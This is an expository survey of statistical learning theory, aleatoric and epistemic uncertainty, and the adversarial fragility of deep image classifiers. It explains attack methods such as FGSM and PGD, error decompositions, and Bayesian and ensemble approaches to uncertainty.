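# Model uncertainty in statistical learning and the adversarial fragility of deep networks

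## Basic terms of statistical learning and adversarial examples

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how to infer a general rule from a limited number of examples. It began in Russia in the 1960s, and researchers still use much of its vocabulary to discuss machine learning, including the deep neural networks that recognise images and speech. A rule inferred from a sample can be wrong about new cases. Model uncertainty, in the broad sense, is uncertainty about where the rule is wrong and by how much. A deep network that labels almost every ordinary photograph correctly can also give a wrong label, often with high confidence, after someone changes the photograph too slightly to see. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

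### Learning from a sample

In supervised learning, the learner is given training pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, each consisting of an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and a label, such as "cat". The aim is to find a function that predicts the labels of new inputs. The standard setting, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) describe for non-specialists in *Statistical Learning Theory*, assumes that every pair, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same joint probability distribution $P$ over inputs and labels. This distribution can have any shape, and the learner does not know it.

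That is a strong assumption. A collection of handwritten digits from many writers comes close to meeting it. In drug discovery it fails because laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists pick by hand which compounds to test, and the labelled compounds are not a random sample of any population. The assumption also fails whenever conditions change between training and use.

Because $P$ covers labels as well as inputs, the same input can have different labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, even the best guess at that height is wrong 40% of the time, and more data will not reduce that error.

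A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. For classification the simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss on data from the true distribution,

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Nobody can compute this without knowing $P$. What one can compute is the average loss on the training sample, the *empirical risk*,

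$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

*Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing the predictor with the lowest value of this average. The predictor always comes from a *hypothesis class* $\mathcal{H}$, the set of predictors available to the learning method, such as all straight lines or every function that a given network can compute as its weights vary.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses separate notation for three predictors. The *Bayes-optimal predictor* $f^*$ gives the answer with the lowest expected loss under the true $P$ for each input. The predictor $h^*$ is the best in the class, and it may fall short of $f^*$ if the class is badly chosen. The predictor $\hat h$ is what the learning method returns from its finite sample. The gaps between these predictors correspond to different kinds of uncertainty.

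*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) presents the theory's central guarantee about $\hat h$. Given a suitable hypothesis class, a tolerance and a small probability of failure, there is a sample size, the same for every $P$, beyond which the risk of $\hat h$ is within the tolerance of the risk of $h^*$, except with that small probability. The guarantee is relative to the class, so it is worth little if every predictor in the class is poor. It also concerns an average over $P$, which matters for what follows. Sterkenburg adds that many researchers doubt whether the theory can explain why deep networks generalise, though he thinks parts of it may survive in whatever replaces it.

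### What a deep classifier computes

A deep network alternates two operations. It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, then applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate, and repeats this layer after layer. In the notation of Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, a network with $L$ layers is

$$\Phi(x)=A_L\,\sigma(A_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(A_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_{L-1})+b_L ,$$

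and a common choice of $\sigma$ is $\max\{x,0\}$, which makes the whole function piecewise linear. For a problem with $K$ classes the output is a list of $K$ scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The class with the largest number is the prediction, and that number is the *confidence*.

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the softmax formula does not guarantee calibration. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and average confidence across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

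Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of that time were badly overconfident, while a small five-layer network of an older design was not. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training keeps raising its confidence because doing so still lowers the training loss. The finding is not a general rule. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that for some newer families of network, calibration deteriorates so slowly as the data shift that the loss of accuracy is probably the bigger practical worry. Calibration, like risk, is an average over a distribution, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be confidently wrong on inputs that the distribution hardly ever produces.

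### The discovery of adversarial examples

Work on deliberate evasion began with spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues drew attention to the problem in neural networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image $x$ and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change $r$ (in Euclidean length) that made the network give $x+r$ that label, keeping all pixel values within their legal range. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and the altered image was hard to tell from the original.

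On handwritten digits, these changes cause far more errors than larger random noise does. One small network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.64%. Changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them.

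Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool a network trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half caused 5.9% errors in a network trained on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the adversarial changes to a size of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size gave 2.7%. The original network failed every time, so the accidents of its training sample matter, but they cannot fully explain the errors.

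"Intriguing properties of neural networks" conjectured that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals. The paper acknowledged that it was not known how often such points occur.

### Risk with an adversary

To measure fragility one has to fix how large a change counts as small. The usual device is a *norm ball*: all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Under the Euclidean norm $\ell_2$ the distance is ordinary length. Under the maximum norm $\ell_\infty$ it is the largest change in any one coordinate, so the ball allows every pixel to change at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. The *robust risk* then replaces each input by the worst one in its ball:

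$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this quantity as a training objective as well as an evaluation measure. It equals the ordinary risk when $\varepsilon=0$ and never decreases as $\varepsilon$ grows.

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) shows that the robust risk under $P$ equals the ordinary risk under a second distribution, obtained from $P$ by moving every input to its worst neighbour. An adversary therefore breaks the assumption that training and test data share a distribution, and the test distribution changes with the predictor.

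The ball stands in for changes that do not affect the correct label. This is reasonable for photographs when $\varepsilon$ is small, but it is much less clear what should replace the ball for other kinds of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reprint a scathing film review that a model classified as negative, then as positive after a single "this" became "that". No pixel distance captures why that change is trivial. *Position* (2025) argues that the problems are even harder to define, solve and evaluate for general-purpose language models. The definitions remain most precise for image classifiers.

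### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that adversarial examples arise from the linearity of deep networks rather than from extreme non-linearity. Changing an input $x$ by $\delta$ moves a linear score $w^\top x$ by $w^\top\delta$. If no coordinate may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the score rises most when each coordinate moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, these small changes all push the score the same way and add up to $\varepsilon m n$.

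Take the colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ input values. Suppose every weight is $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and each input may change by $8/255$, about 3% of its range. The worst change moves the score by

$$3{,}072\times0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx0.96 .$$

Now let each input change by the same amount but with a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel. The average movement is zero and the standard deviation is

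$$\sqrt{3{,}072}\times0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx0.017 .$$

The worst change moves the score $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 55, times as far as a typical random change. If the score is the log-odds of "cat" and starts at 0.5, the probability of "cat" is 0.62. Random changes typically leave it between 0.618 and 0.627, while the worst change lowers it to 0.39 and flips the answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that random signs move the score even half as far as the worst change does is below $10^{-166}$. A classifier can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be fragile. The example assumes that the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs $n$ grows; if they shrink, the effect grows more slowly with $n$.

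For a real network, Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as linear near $x$ and changed each coordinate of the input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This *fast gradient sign method* needs only one gradient computation. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon=0.25$, it made a deep network with piecewise linear units misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9%, so the phenomenon does not require depth.

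Linearity would also explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, since different networks trained on the same task would end up with similar weights. In support of this explanation, when the deep network and the shallow one both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the premise of the linear explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks, by computing where a piecewise linear network passes from one linear piece to another along a line. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more boundaries than a random one. The paper calls the linear assumption falsified. That seems right for the strict version, in which one linear piece contains both points. The result is less decisive against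 a looser version, because a path may cross many boundaries while the slope changes little at each. The arithmetic of the linear case still proves that high dimension is enough for fragility, but leaves open whether it is the main cause in a given network.

### Attacks and what they measure

The maximum inside the robust risk is hard to compute for a deep network, so researchers estimate it with attacks. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack of a given size. The most common attack is projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient-sign step many times with a smaller step size and returns to the nearest point in the ball whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. This is evidence that the attack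 rarely misses points with much higher loss, though they noted that isolated points of this kind could exist.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a *transferred* attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes that they also fool the target. This is one kind of black-box attack; in another, the attacker sends queries to the target and observes the answers. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability separately. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on perturbed inputs had 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transferred attacks and 46% under the strongest white-box attack. On handwritten digits, the figures were above 95% and 89%.

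In an *adaptive* attack, the attacker knows the particular defence and designs the attack around it. The term "white-box" does not always imply this, because authors have used it loosely. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that many papers claimed white-box security against an attacker unaware of any defence. Such an attacker is very weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven defences, recommends specifying what the attacker knows instead of relying on these labels, and granting the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model.

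When one attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) stresses. The paper recommends testing the attack by making the permitted change to the input very large. Accuracy should then fall to the level of random guessing, and if it does not, something is wrong with the attack. Despite this advice, *Auto-ART* (2026) still describes a recurring pattern in which benchmark scores improve steadily while individual claims of robustness fail under stronger attacks.

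### Low risk and unrepresented uncertainty

A classifier can have low risk and still be this fragile. If its risk under the 0–1 loss is 2%, it misclassifies 2% of inputs drawn from $P$, yet almost every input may be close to one that it misclassifies. If a region has probability one in a million under $P$, the classifier's behavior there can change its risk by at most one in a million, and an ordinary test set will probably contain no point from that region. Hartmann and Richter make the same criticism of expected loss as a measure of performance, and add that neural networks usually "don't know when they don't know", meaning that their outputs contain no reliable measure of uncertainty.

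A model can make mistakes with low confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function network, whose score for a class is high only near a stored centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. The network could not replace a deep network, however, because it generalised poorly. Averaging the outputs of several networks did not solve the problem either. An ensemble of twelve separately trained networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed to fool the whole ensemble.

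These results leave two possibilities. Fragility may be a form of uncertainty that the learner fails to represent. If so, a learner that tracked what its training sample leaves undetermined would be less confident on adversarial inputs, or would answer differently. Or fragility may be a separate defect that would persist even in a learner that represented its uncertainty accurately.

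## Where uncertainty enters when a model is learned from data

A classifier may give two labels a probability of one half each for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare tossing a fair coin with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the second. The coin toss involves *aleatoric uncertainty*, randomness in the outcome that remains even when the true probabilities are known. The guess about the word involves *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A softmax output is a single set of probabilities, so it does not separate the two. If adversarial fragility is a kind of uncertainty that networks fail to represent, it is presumably epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty has several sources, and more training data does not remove all of them.

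### From the true distribution to the trained predictor

The chain starts with the true conditional distribution $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. Aleatoric uncertainty enters here, as in the earlier example of guessing a person's sex from height.

The hypothesis class opens the next gap. The excess risk of its best predictor, $p^*$, over $p$ is the *approximation error*.

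Training then adds two random ingredients. One is the sample $D$, since another draw of $n$ examples would have produced another predictor. The other, written $\gamma$, covers the initial weights, the order of the data and similar choices, so the result of training is $\hat p_{D,\gamma}$. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, separate three effects at this stage:

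- *Data uncertainty* is the variation in the trained predictor that comes from $D$.
- *Procedural uncertainty* is the variation that comes from $\gamma$, and it can persist even with infinite data.
- *Estimation bias* is the systematic gap between the average trained predictor and $p^*$.

Estimation bias arises because samples are finite and because training uses regularisation, which includes penalties and other methods that stop a network from fitting noise. A penalty that favours smooth functions will make nearly every trained network miss a rapid oscillation in the true function, whatever the sample and the starting weights, so retraining will usually produce a similar mistake.

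*Distributional uncertainty* enters last, when test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. It is the hardest to bound. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that one can estimate a coin's bias from a series of tosses and put an interval around the estimate, but not if someone may swap the coin between tosses.

### Two decompositions of the error

Jiménez and colleagues turn this chain into equations for any *strictly proper* loss. A loss on predicted distributions is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true distribution. Squared error on probabilities and the log loss $-\log q(y)$ are both strictly proper. $H_\ell(p)$ denotes the expected loss from predicting the true distribution $p$, and $D_\ell(p,q)$ denotes the extra expected loss from predicting $q$ instead.

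The average trained predictor $\bar p$ is the distribution with the smallest average divergence to the predictors that training could have returned:

$$\bar p(\cdot\mid x)=\arg\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{D,\gamma}\big[D_\ell(q,\hat p_{D,\gamma}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

For squared error this is the ordinary mean. For log loss it is the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Its excess risk over the truth splits into two parts:

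$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_\ell(p,\bar p)\big]=\underbrace{R(p^*)-R(p)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\bar p)-R(p^*)}_{\text{estimation bias}}.$$

The estimation bias is a difference in risk, and it need not be harmful. Unlike the approximation error, it can be negative, because $\bar p$ need not belong to the hypothesis class. For instance, a decision stump makes a single yes-or-no split, but an average of many stumps can behave like a larger tree and may have lower risk than any one stump.

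The second decomposition covers the expected loss of a single trained predictor at a fixed input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D,\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[\ell(\hat p_{D,\gamma},y)\big]=\underbrace{H_\ell(p)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{D_\ell(p,\bar p)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,\gamma}\big[D_\ell(\bar p,\hat p_{D,\gamma})\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

For squared error, the law of total variance splits the last term further into the average variance between training runs on the same sample (procedural) and the variance between the averages for different samples (data).

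A small example shows how the terms fit together. Suppose that the true probability of label 1 is 0.7 at every input, that no predictor in the class can output more than 0.65, and that regularisation pulls the average trained predictor down to 0.60. Let the standard deviation be 0.06 between samples and 0.02 between runs on one sample. With the squared loss $(y-q)^2$, the terms are:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
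|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | $0.7\times0.3$ | 0.2100 |
| Approximation error | $(0.7-0.65)^2$ | 0.0025 |
| Estimation bias | $(0.7-0.60)^2-(0.7-0.65)^2$ | 0.0075 |
| Data | $0.06^2$ | 0.0036 |
| Procedural | $0.02^2$ | 0.0004 |
| Expected loss | sum | 0.2240 |

Retraining the model on fresh samples can reveal the last two sources, which total 0.0040, but not the two bias terms, which total 0.0100, because computing the bias terms requires the true $p$. Neither decomposition includes distributional uncertainty, since both assume that training and test data come from the same distribution.

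### The meanings of "model uncertainty"

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a coarser scheme, with only two parts besides aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty is the gap between the Bayes-optimal predictor $f^*$ and $h^*$, the best predictor in the class. Approximation uncertainty is the gap between $h^*$ and the trained predictor $\hat h$, so despite its name it excludes the approximation error. They also warn that if "model" means a single fitted predictor instead of a whole class, "model uncertainty" suggests uncertainty about which member of the class is right, which they call approximation uncertainty.

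*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses "model uncertainty" more broadly, to mean all epistemic uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) uses "data uncertainty" for doubts about how a dataset relates to the real world. The table compares the vocabularies.

| Where it enters | Hüllermeier and Waegeman | Jiménez and colleagues | Gruber and colleagues |
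|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels given the input | aleatoric | aleatoric | aleatoric |
| Best in class against truth | model uncertainty | model uncertainty (approximation error) | model uncertainty |
| Average trained predictor against best in class | approximation uncertainty | model uncertainty (estimation bias) | part of the bias, which they link to model uncertainty |
| Variation between samples | approximation uncertainty | estimation uncertainty (data) | estimation uncertainty |
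| Variation between training runs | no separate term | estimation uncertainty (procedural) | no separate term |
| Different data at deployment | outside the fixed setting | distributional uncertainty | data uncertainty |

How model uncertainty is defined affects whether deep networks have it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold that model uncertainty in their narrow sense essentially disappears for deep networks, because such a flexible class contains a predictor close to the truth. Jiménez and colleagues agree that the approximation error vanishes for classes that can approximate any function, but they also count estimation bias as model uncertainty. Flexibility does not remove this bias, because training may never find the right function even if the class contains it.

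### Errors and gaps in the data

Gruber and colleagues reject the claim about flexible networks on the more basic ground that it assumes the data include all the relevant features, measured without error.

Suppose the data omit a variable $z$ whose two values, 0 and 1, are equally common. For a given recorded input, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when $z=1$ and 0.1 when $z=0$. Without $z$, the best prediction is 0.5 and the variance of the label is 0.25. Recording $z$ would remove 0.16 of this variance, which comes from the difference between the two groups, and leave 0.09 as noise. All 0.25 is therefore aleatoric relative to the recorded input, but only 0.09 is aleatoric when $z$ is also recorded. If the noise also differs between the groups, a model without $z$ can overstate it for some cases and understate it for others.

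Errors in the inputs have a similar effect. A low-resolution photograph, for example, loses detail from the scene, which makes the label appear more random.

Errors in the labels do something worse, because they change what the network learns. Let the true probability of class 1 at some input be 0.9, and let annotators reverse every label with probability 0.1. The recorded labels are then 1 with probability

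$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82 .$$

A network with unlimited data and perfect flexibility converges to 0.82. Because there are more true 1s than true 0s, the symmetric mistakes turn more 1s into 0s than 0s into 1s, so they do not cancel out. They would cancel only if the two classes were equally likely at every input, and then the input would carry no information about the class.

Labels also depend on who assigns them. Gruber and colleagues cite a comparison of experts who coded survey respondents' occupations. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of cases, while experts within the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model trained on one institute's labels therefore learns coding habits that do not carry over to another. Dropping incomplete records can also bias a model. The remaining data give the right distribution of labels for a given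 input only if, for that input, the chance that a record is incomplete does not depend on its label.

These cases do not refute Hüllermeier and Waegeman if the target is the distribution of the *recorded* label given the *recorded* input. A flexible class can approximate that distribution as closely as one likes, which is all their claim requires. Gruber and colleagues ask about the true label, or about the label given everything relevant, and a more flexible class does not close the gap between those targets and the recorded data. Their question is usually more useful to someone who wants to rely on the predictions.

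### Young's two-region example

In all of these cases, more data of the same kind does not remove all of the error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) isolates the difficulty with a two-point example. The input $X$ is either 0 or 1. A single fair coin flip first fixes a hidden bit $J$. At $X=0$, every label is a new fair coin flip, independent of $J$. At $X=1$, the label equals $J$. All the training data come from $X=0$, and the task is to predict the label at $X=1$.

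A training set of any size has the same probability under either value of $J$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $J=1$ therefore stays at one half however many examples arrive, and so does the prediction at $X=1$. The uncertainty there, measured by entropy, stays at $\log 2\approx0.693$ (one bit). None of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew $J$ could predict the label perfectly. A single labelled example from $X=1$ would determine $J$ and remove all of the uncertainty.

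At $X=0$ the correct prediction is also one half, and the entropy is again $\log2$, but there the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. This case is like the coin, and the previous one is like the Swahili word, except that the learner now has unlimited data and none of it reduces the uncertainty in the previous case.

Young concludes that an uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of collecting data. Let $U(n)$ be the epistemic uncertainty at the query after $n$ training examples, and let $U_\rho$ be what remains after unlimited further draws from the training distribution. Then $U(n)-U_\rho$ is *sample-reducible*, because more of the same data removes it. The part of $U_\rho$ that data from another source can remove is *mechanism-reducible*. Aleatoric uncertainty is in neither part. In the example, the sample-reducible part is zero and the mechanism-reducible part is $\log2$. If the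 label at $X=1$ equals $J$ only 90% of the time, the total is still 0.693, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 is mechanism-reducible.

Rare regions behave almost the same way as the example's region, which has probability exactly zero in training. Suppose each training input falls at $X=1$ with probability $\eta$ and the labels there are noiseless. The uncertainty disappears as soon as one such input appears, so after $n$ examples it averages $(1-\eta)^n\log2$. If $\eta$ is one in a million, 10,000 examples remove about 1% of the uncertainty. Young proves bounds of the same form for noisy labels, with the number of samples needed growing like $1/\eta$.

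More data can even increase the uncertainty. In another of Young's constructions, the candidate explanations are smooth random functions that behave alike over the training region and differ in amplitude outside it. Adding training points makes each candidate's prediction at the query more precise, so the predictions move further apart, but the added points provide no evidence about which candidate is right. As the number of training points increased from 2 to 32, the epistemic term at one query rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145.

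This holds only if the learner makes no assumptions that connect the two regions. If it assumed that nearby inputs usually share a label, or that one rule governs both regions, data from one would be evidence about the other. Image classifiers do rely on such assumptions, so how far the example applies to them is an empirical question.

### Does the distinction hold up?

Young's example yields a formal contradiction. Researchers commonly *define* epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes, and commonly *measure* it by the mutual information between the unknown quantity (here $J$) and the label. In the example, all the uncertainty is epistemic by this measure, but none of it is by the definition. Young accepts that most practitioners, if asked, would say "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data or other, but argues that their methods rely on the literal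 definition. One method collects more samples from the same source for inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, and another validates an estimator by checking that its values shrink as the dataset grows.

The reply has some support in the older literature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treated the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to a setting, meaning the input space, the label space, the hypothesis class and the distribution $P$. In their example, two classes overlap when described by one feature and separate when a second is added, so aleatoric uncertainty becomes epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* makes the same point about richer models. On this view, Young has changed $P$, so the classification can be expected to change too. The theorem is still useful because it shows that leaving the setting unstated can produce a contradiction rather than just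 vagueness.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object instead that two terms cannot cover all the quantities that interest researchers. They find "aleatoric uncertainty" used for the randomness of the process that generated the training data, the randomness of the evaluation data, the uncertainty a model would retain after infinite data, and the current estimate of that remaining uncertainty from a model trained on finite data. These can all differ. A model's predictions express beliefs that need not match any real process, and a model trained on coin tosses to estimate the coin's bias predicts a different kind of quantity from its training data.

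Their replacement starts from a decision and its loss. Let $b_n$ be the model's beliefs about an unknown $z$ after $n$ observations. The uncertainty in those beliefs is the lowest expected loss that any action $a$ achieves *if the beliefs are correct*,

$$h(b_n)=\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim b_n}[\ell(a,z)] .$$

The uncertainty $h$ is the variance under squared error and the entropy under log loss. Its reducible part is the amount by which one expects $h$ to fall, given a stated way of gathering new data and updating on it. Accuracy against the real world is a separate quantity, so a model can have very low uncertainty and be badly wrong, as when a network misclassifies an adversarial image with 98% confidence. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) instead puts both quantities in one formula, with a bias term for the comparison with the world and variance and entropy terms for the uncertainty.

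Other critics doubt that the two parts can be told apart in practice. Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2025 conference blog post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci for the claims that the definitions can contradict each other and that practical estimates of the two parts can be strongly correlated. Gruber and colleagues add that total uncertainty is not always the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. One of their examples is the prediction interval in linear regression, where the widths of the two parts do not add. This example is weaker than it looks, because the variances of the two parts do add when the noise level is known.

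Some researchers still defend the distinction, or at least use it with care. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain even with perfect knowledge of $p(y\mid x)$, and accepts that recording more features can reduce it. Under that definition, the uncertainty at $X=1$ in Young's example is clearly epistemic, whether or not more training data would help. There is also practical evidence from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label next. In work cited by Gruber and colleagues, choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing at random or by total entropy, while examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

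The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty seems sound once the recorded features, the hypothesis class and the source of data are fixed. But calling uncertainty epistemic does not mean that more of the same data will reduce it, and this matters most for unusual inputs.

### A hypothesis about adversarial inputs

The two-region example suggests that deep networks may be fragile because adversarial inputs lie where the training data leave the label undetermined, as at $X=1$. Ordinary images would then carry little information about the correct label there, and errors there would barely raise the ordinary risk. This hypothesis still needs to be tested, since Young's constructions contain no adversary.

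The hypothesis must be more precise before anyone can test it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe version space learning, an idealised method that keeps every predictor in a given class that is consistent with noise-free training data and treats a label as settled only if all of them agree. In one of their illustrations, each predictor is a rectangle that labels the points inside it positive. The data settle the labels of two of three query points if the sides must be parallel to the axes, but none if the rectangles may also tilt. For a class as flexible as a deep network, almost no unseen input would have a settled label, including the ordinary test images that networks classify correctly. So the hypothesis has to be that *plausible* predictors, under some reasonable prior or training method, disagree more about the label at adversarial inputs than at ordinary ones.

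At $X=1$ the correct Bayesian answer is one half, whereas deep networks tend to be confident on adversarial inputs. The hypothesis therefore needs the further assumption that training produces a confident answer where the data do not determine one. Training would also have to produce much the same answer each time, because different networks often make the same mistake on the same adversarial image. Shared estimation bias could explain that agreement. A rival hypothesis could also explain it, namely that the training data do determine the network's answer, through patterns that predict labels well but that people do not use.

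A learner that represents its epistemic uncertainty accurately should be unsure at adversarial inputs if the training data leave the label open there, but confidently wrong if the data favour the wrong label. Labelled examples of perturbed images could help in either case, so an improvement from adversarial training would not by itself show which of the two accounts is right.

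## How uncertainty is measured and what the measures leave out

Testing whether plausible predictors disagree more at adversarial inputs than at ordinary ones requires a collection of such predictors and a numerical measure of their disagreement. Researchers usually represent the collection as a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over predictive distributions. An ordinary two-class network gives one probability for a class, say 0.7. A second-order distribution gives the plausibility of every value this probability might have. It may put nearly all its weight close to 0.7 or spread it from 0.4 to 1, and the spread represents epistemic uncertainty.

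### Bayes' rule over the weights

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights $w$. The starting point is a prior $p(w)$, fixed before training. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior,

$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w),$$

and the prediction for a new input averages over it:

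$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw .$$

Each $w$ gives one predictive distribution at $x$, so the posterior over weights produces a second-order distribution there. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) explains that the integral over the weights has no closed form for neural networks, so researchers have to approximate it.

Ordinary training avoids the problem by keeping only the posterior's highest point and discarding the rest of the distribution, including its spread. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, point out that minimising a regularised loss is equivalent to finding this point. For example, a penalty on the squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

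Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its motion using gradients, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the long-run sequence of positions a sample from the posterior. The method is exact in the limit of infinitely many steps, but it requires intensive computation. According to *Looking at the posterior* (2022), the most accurate approximations rely on it, and researchers have applied it to networks as large as a 20-layer convolutional network.

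*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions, such as an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its parameters to maximise a lower bound on the probability of the training data. The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian around the weights from ordinary training, using the curvature of the loss there. Both methods need less computation than sampling, but Jiménez and colleagues note that they often cover only one region of good weights, although a network may have many.

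*Monte Carlo dropout* requires even less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. If this continues at test time, repeated passes over the same input give different predictions, which one can interpret as samples from an approximate posterior.

### Ensembles and evidential networks

A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately on the same data, with different initial weights and data order. The ensemble averages their predictions, and their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented the method as a non-Bayesian alternative. The method trained each member with a proper loss, and the paper also tested adversarial training to smooth the predictions. Later authors often interpret the members as samples from an approximate posterior,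 but the training procedure determines which solutions appear and need not find each one in proportion to its posterior probability.

Most ensembles are small because larger ones take more compute. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, put the usual size at five to ten members and warn that a sample this small will miss the less probable predictions.

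A single *evidential network* measures uncertainty in one pass. It outputs the parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of $K$ probabilities that sum to one. With two classes, $(1,1)$ and $(50,50)$ both give an average prediction of one half. But $(1,1)$ makes every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible, with a variance of 0.083, while $(50,50)$ concentrates the distribution near one half, with a variance of 0.0025.

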